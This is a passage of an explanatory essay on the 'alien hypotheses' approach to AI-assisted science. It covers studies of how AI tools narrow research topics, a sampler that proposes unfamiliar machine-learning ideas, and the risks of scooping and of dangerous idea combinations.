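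3. An AI that imitates scientists adds more of the same.
4. An AI that knows where scientists are can search elsewhere.
5. AI will therefore help science more by complementing scientists than by imitating them.

### Why scientists crowd

Evans told the University of Chicago in 2023 that scientists survive by getting others to use their ideas, and that they do this best by staying "close to the pack". Duede and Evans (2024) give a less cynical reason for staying close in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*. A field can't judge new work unless its members share methods and standards, and scientists can't trust results they don't understand. So they settle on a few methods, which yield less over time because scientists use them first on the problems they suit best.

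Their example is early AI research. Programs that followed explicit rules did well at chess and theorem proving, and these successes drew interest and money away from neural networks. Rule-based programs then stalled on problems without clear rules. But as Duede and Evans acknowledge, computers at the time lacked the power and data that neural networks needed. More researchers working on neural networks might not have got much further, and some areas are neglected because nobody yet has the means to work on them.

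They also cite research on eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After these deaths, the scientists' collaborators contributed less to the field and outsiders contributed more. The outsiders often used different approaches and attracted wide attention. This suggests that a crowd of researchers can keep good ideas out of a field, which is a somewhat different problem from running out of good ideas.

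### Imitation, augmentation and complement

In their 2022 preprint, Sourati and Evans contrast their approach with two older traditions. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, made humans the standard of intelligence. Pioneers such as Douglas Engelbart and J. C. R. Licklider instead wanted to help people handle information more easily, through tools like the screen and the mouse. Sourati and Evans object that neither approach suits problems on which millions of scientists already compete. A machine that imitates people produces ideas they would have had, and a better tool mostly helps them reach those ideas sooner.

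Making a discovery sooner can still be very valuable. Suppose that each year of having a treatment is worth the same, and ignore the cost of testing. If an AI proposes a drug with a 30% chance of working that scientists would have tried in two years anyway, the expected gain is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years of treatment. For a stranger proposal with a 5% chance of working, which scientists would have taken 20 years to reach, the expected gain is 0.05 × 20 = 1 year. If its chance were 2%, the gain would be only 0.4 years. Proposing ideas that scientists would take longer to reach is better if the wait grows by a larger factor than the chance of success falls, and nobody knows whether it does without laboratory tests.

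Complementing scientists also differs less from imitating them than the argument implies. The alien method learns what is plausible from scientists' own abstracts, so it differs from scientists only in which of their ideas it combines.

### Does AI narrow science?

Evans has since co-authored a large study of how scientists use AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to identify papers whose authors had used AI, based on titles and abstracts. It identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.875 when checked against experts' labels.

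Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the team compared people with similar early careers, though it says it can't fully establish that AI caused the advantage.

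To measure the range of topics, the team turned each title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. They then drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers, and calculated each batch's "knowledge extent":

knowledge extent = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the batch, so the measure is the distance from c to the farthest paper. Its median was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also prompted less exchange. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, a pattern the authors call "lonely crowds".

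A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost none of the differences in where scientists adopted AI. The availability of data seemed to matter much more. On Big Brains, Evans pointed out that large datasets exist because scientists had already judged those topics the most promising. AI then draws even more scientists to the same topics, even if none of them is trying to follow the others.

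The team found that AI papers cover a 4.63% smaller volume of topics than other papers, but it didn't compare science before and after AI. The abstract nevertheless describes the result as AI adoption shrinking the volume of topics studied, and the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* applies the figure to the topics studied "overall". Adding AI papers to the literature doesn't remove any topics from it, so science as a whole narrows only if AI draws people away from what they would otherwise have studied, which this comparison doesn't measure. Shared vocabulary may also account for part of the gap, since abstracts that mention neural networks are similar in that respect whatever their subject.

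The study is also only indirect evidence for the claim that AI imitating scientists produces more of the same research. Most of the AI in the study analyzes data, whereas Sourati and Evans discuss systems that choose hypotheses.

AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after its release, basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug development has not shown a similar increase so far. AlphaFold learned from a field rich in data, but it gave biologists predicted structures for proteins that had no known structure. Whether AI narrows research may therefore depend on whether it only uses existing data or also fills gaps in them.

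### Cultural and cognitive aliens

Hao and colleagues conclude that AI should help scientists gather new types of data as well as analyze the data they have. Evans made the same case earlier, on Big Brains in 2025, while distinguishing "cultural" from "cognitive" aliens.

A cultural alien has ideas that are unfamiliar only because of how scientists are trained and organized. Evans told Axios in 2023 that the alien hypotheses were unfamiliar in this way, and that people could have come up with them if science education worked differently. A chemist who had never thought of testing a certain compound could still see why it was worth testing. Evans would like each graduate student to be an experiment in combining distant fields. If he is right, universities could get some of the benefit of cultural aliens without AI.

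A cognitive alien would have senses or concepts that humans lack. In their 2021 preprint, Sourati and Evans had already imagined another class of hypotheses that overcome limits shared by all human minds, such as our inability to search through complex combinations of drugs. The roughly 4,000 drugs in their pool form about 8 million pairs and 10.7 billion triples.

By 2025 Evans was emphasizing the senses more. He told Big Brains that some dogs can smell Parkinson's disease years before other tests detect it, and that medical scans may leave out information a machine could use because engineers simplified them for human eyes. He thinks language models are poor candidates for cognitive aliens because they have no new senses. He wants AI to learn what to look for and to help build new instruments, since big advances in understanding have tended to follow new ways of measuring.

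The 2023 method and the 2025 proposal are technically almost separate projects. Building a cultural alien requires a map of what scientists know, which the hypergraph provides. That map would be little help in designing a better sensor, so even if the 2023 method succeeded completely, it would be weak evidence for the 2025 proposal.

### A cultural alien for machine learning

Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the cultural alien for research on language models. They had a language model break the methods of 16,068 conference papers into short statements, then grouped similar statements to get 273 recurring "idea atoms", each describing a technique or mechanism. A paper contains about three atoms on average, so the team treated a set of three as a research idea.

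Path length is of little use here because machine-learning researchers use such a wide range of atoms. Ten authors together have used 89% of the atoms. From one atom, one step through a shared paper reaches about 55% of the atoms, and two steps reach all of them.

Random walks perform better. The team tested whether each method could tell combinations within reach of many authors from those within reach of only one or two unusually broad ones. Given one of each, the random-walk embedding ranked them correctly about 95% of the time, and the team's measure did so more than 99.9% of the time. The test somewhat favors the team's measure because it learned directly from the lists of atoms each author had used.

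Their sampler combines two learned scores. For coherence, a small neural network learns to predict a paper's atoms one at a time. The score for a set S of n atoms is

C(S) = (1/n) Σₜ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

which is high when each atom is a likely companion to the ones before it.

To measure availability, the team split each author's atoms into two parts and trained a pair of networks to recognize which parts belonged to the same person. The networks can estimate how well a new idea fits an author who has never published it. The availability score is the median of the ten best match scores among 39,791 authors. The median prevents one very broad researcher from making an idea look available to a whole community.

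The sampler puts both scores on a common scale and ranks ideas by (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability, with β = 0.7. The team scored all 3.35 million possible sets, kept the top 300, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write each one up as a proposal. For comparison, they asked Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick 300 novel but feasible sets from the same atoms, either in separate queries or in one batch. Claude wrote up these sets too.

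| Method | Distinct ideas out of 300 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Alien sampler | 225.2 | 4.03 |
| Claude, separate queries | 56.5 | 4.03 |
| Claude, one batch | 197.9 | not rated |
| Gemini, separate queries | 97.4 | 3.68 |
| Gemini, one batch | 182.7 | not rated |
| Random sets | 250.4 | 3.75 |

Counting distinct ideas, with ideas that share atoms counted for less, the sampler produced four times as many as Claude did in separate queries. But those queries didn't include Claude's earlier answers, so repetition was likely. When Claude generated its ideas in one batch, with the earlier ones in context, the sampler's lead was only 14%. Random sets were the most varied, so variety is useful only if the ideas are also good.

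The evidence on quality is limited. Ten people with postgraduate training each rated one idea per method. With so few ratings, even the sampler's lead over random sets may be due to chance. The team used GPT-5.5 to judge larger comparisons. An automated research system ran experiments on ten ideas per method and wrote reports, and GPT-5.5 ranked the sampler's reports slightly above Claude's and far above the random ones. Tiptree Systems, which two of the authors co-founded, funded the work and has an interest in the outcome because it sells research-discovery tools to machine-learning researchers.

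Only two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but eight of the ten finished reports were. The research system, itself built on a Claude model, had drifted toward a popular topic as it refined the ideas. None of the sampler's ten ideas drifted this way. These numbers are small, but Sourati and Evans would predict this drift, because they expect imitation to add more of the same.

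The team also tested the scores on later papers. They rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, ranked 1.14 million sets of three atoms, and checked the top 10,000 against the 2,424 sets that appeared in 2025 papers. Ranking by coherence alone put 762 of the 2,424 in the top 10,000, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Of the 2,424 sets, 1,411 were strictly novel, meaning no earlier paper in the collection had contained all three atoms. The coherence ranking put 29 of these in the top 10,000. Setting β to 0.4 raised that number to 40 but lowered the total from 762 to 453.

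A moderate push away from existing authors helped find new combinations, but it added only 11 hits in a list of 10,000. At β = 0.6 the strictly novel hits fell to 16, and the team generated its 300 ideas at 0.7. The test therefore supports a milder setting than the one the team used. It also can't count the most alien ideas as hits, because anything scientists published within a year was evidently within their reach.

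### The proofs of 2026

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient algorithm can do it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new.

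This counts against two parts of the argument. First, the model found an unfamiliar answer without a map of scientists to steer it away from them, so training on human work doesn't necessarily confine an AI to human ideas. Second, the conjecture was a famous problem that had attracted specialists for years. The returns to their methods may have diminished, but there was still a major result to find.

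But people had posed the conjecture and decided that it mattered. Sourati and Evans are mainly concerned with which questions get asked, and a model that answers an old question in a new way may still choose fashionable questions on its own, as Claude did with interpretability. Strange ideas are also unusually easy to test in mathematics, because a computer can easily check a proof, whereas a strange drug candidate needs a trial.

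### Adoption, understanding, scooping and misuse

That difference matters for Iyad Rahwan's worry that people won't use solutions they find unintuitive. Mathematicians can accept an unintuitive proof once Lean has checked it, but a laboratory has to believe in a compound before paying to test it. Cultural aliens are made of familiar parts, which makes them easier to accept than cognitive aliens would be. In the study, which Rahwan co-authored, human raters gave the sampler's ideas the highest average scores for both novelty and feasibility, though rating a proposal highly is a much smaller commitment than spending a year on it.

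The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett worry more about ideas that scientists accept too easily. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they argue that AI may lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". As research that suits AI tools crowds out other kinds, scientists may also come to believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can handle.

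Evans shares much of this concern. In *After science* (2025), Evans and Duede warned that human control of nature is beginning to outpace understanding of it, which could weaken the curiosity that leads people to ask new questions. Alien hypotheses are meant to counter the crowding that Messeri and Crockett fear, but they are open to the same criticism. They cover only pairings of known materials with known properties, so they can fill gaps only among those pairings. They also come without reasons. Swanson could explain why fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, whereas a high score for an unfamiliar drug only marks it as worth investigating.

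A model that predicts what scientists will do next could also help someone else do it first. Evans raised this problem when he asked Axios, "Can we build more than a scoop machine?" His answer is to use the predictions to steer away from what scientists are likely to do. But anyone who has the model can set β below zero and follow them instead. The published version limits this risk because its list of likely discoverers doesn't identify what each person will find. Evans later told Big Brains that he was trying to build an "AI anthropologist" that would interview the members of a lab, sit in on their meetings and perhaps suggest whom they should talk to. Such a system would contain information about unpublished work, so the lab would need control over who else could use it.

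Finally, scientists may have left an idea alone because it is dangerous or unethical. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their availability score can't detect such cases, and that searching for neglected combinations in fields with harmful uses could turn up such ideas. They recommend applying the method only to low-risk literatures and screening its output before release. These precautions are easy enough to follow for papers on language models, but Sourati and Evans hope to be most useful in work on drugs and chemicals.

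Their hypergraph offers some accidental protection against proposing dangerous combinations. If researchers have published on both halves of such a combination but chosen not to join them, the path between the halves is short, so the model treats the combination as familiar and a positive β lowers its score. The protection fails when a whole community has avoided the subject, because the path is then long and the model can't distinguish the combination from any other gap.
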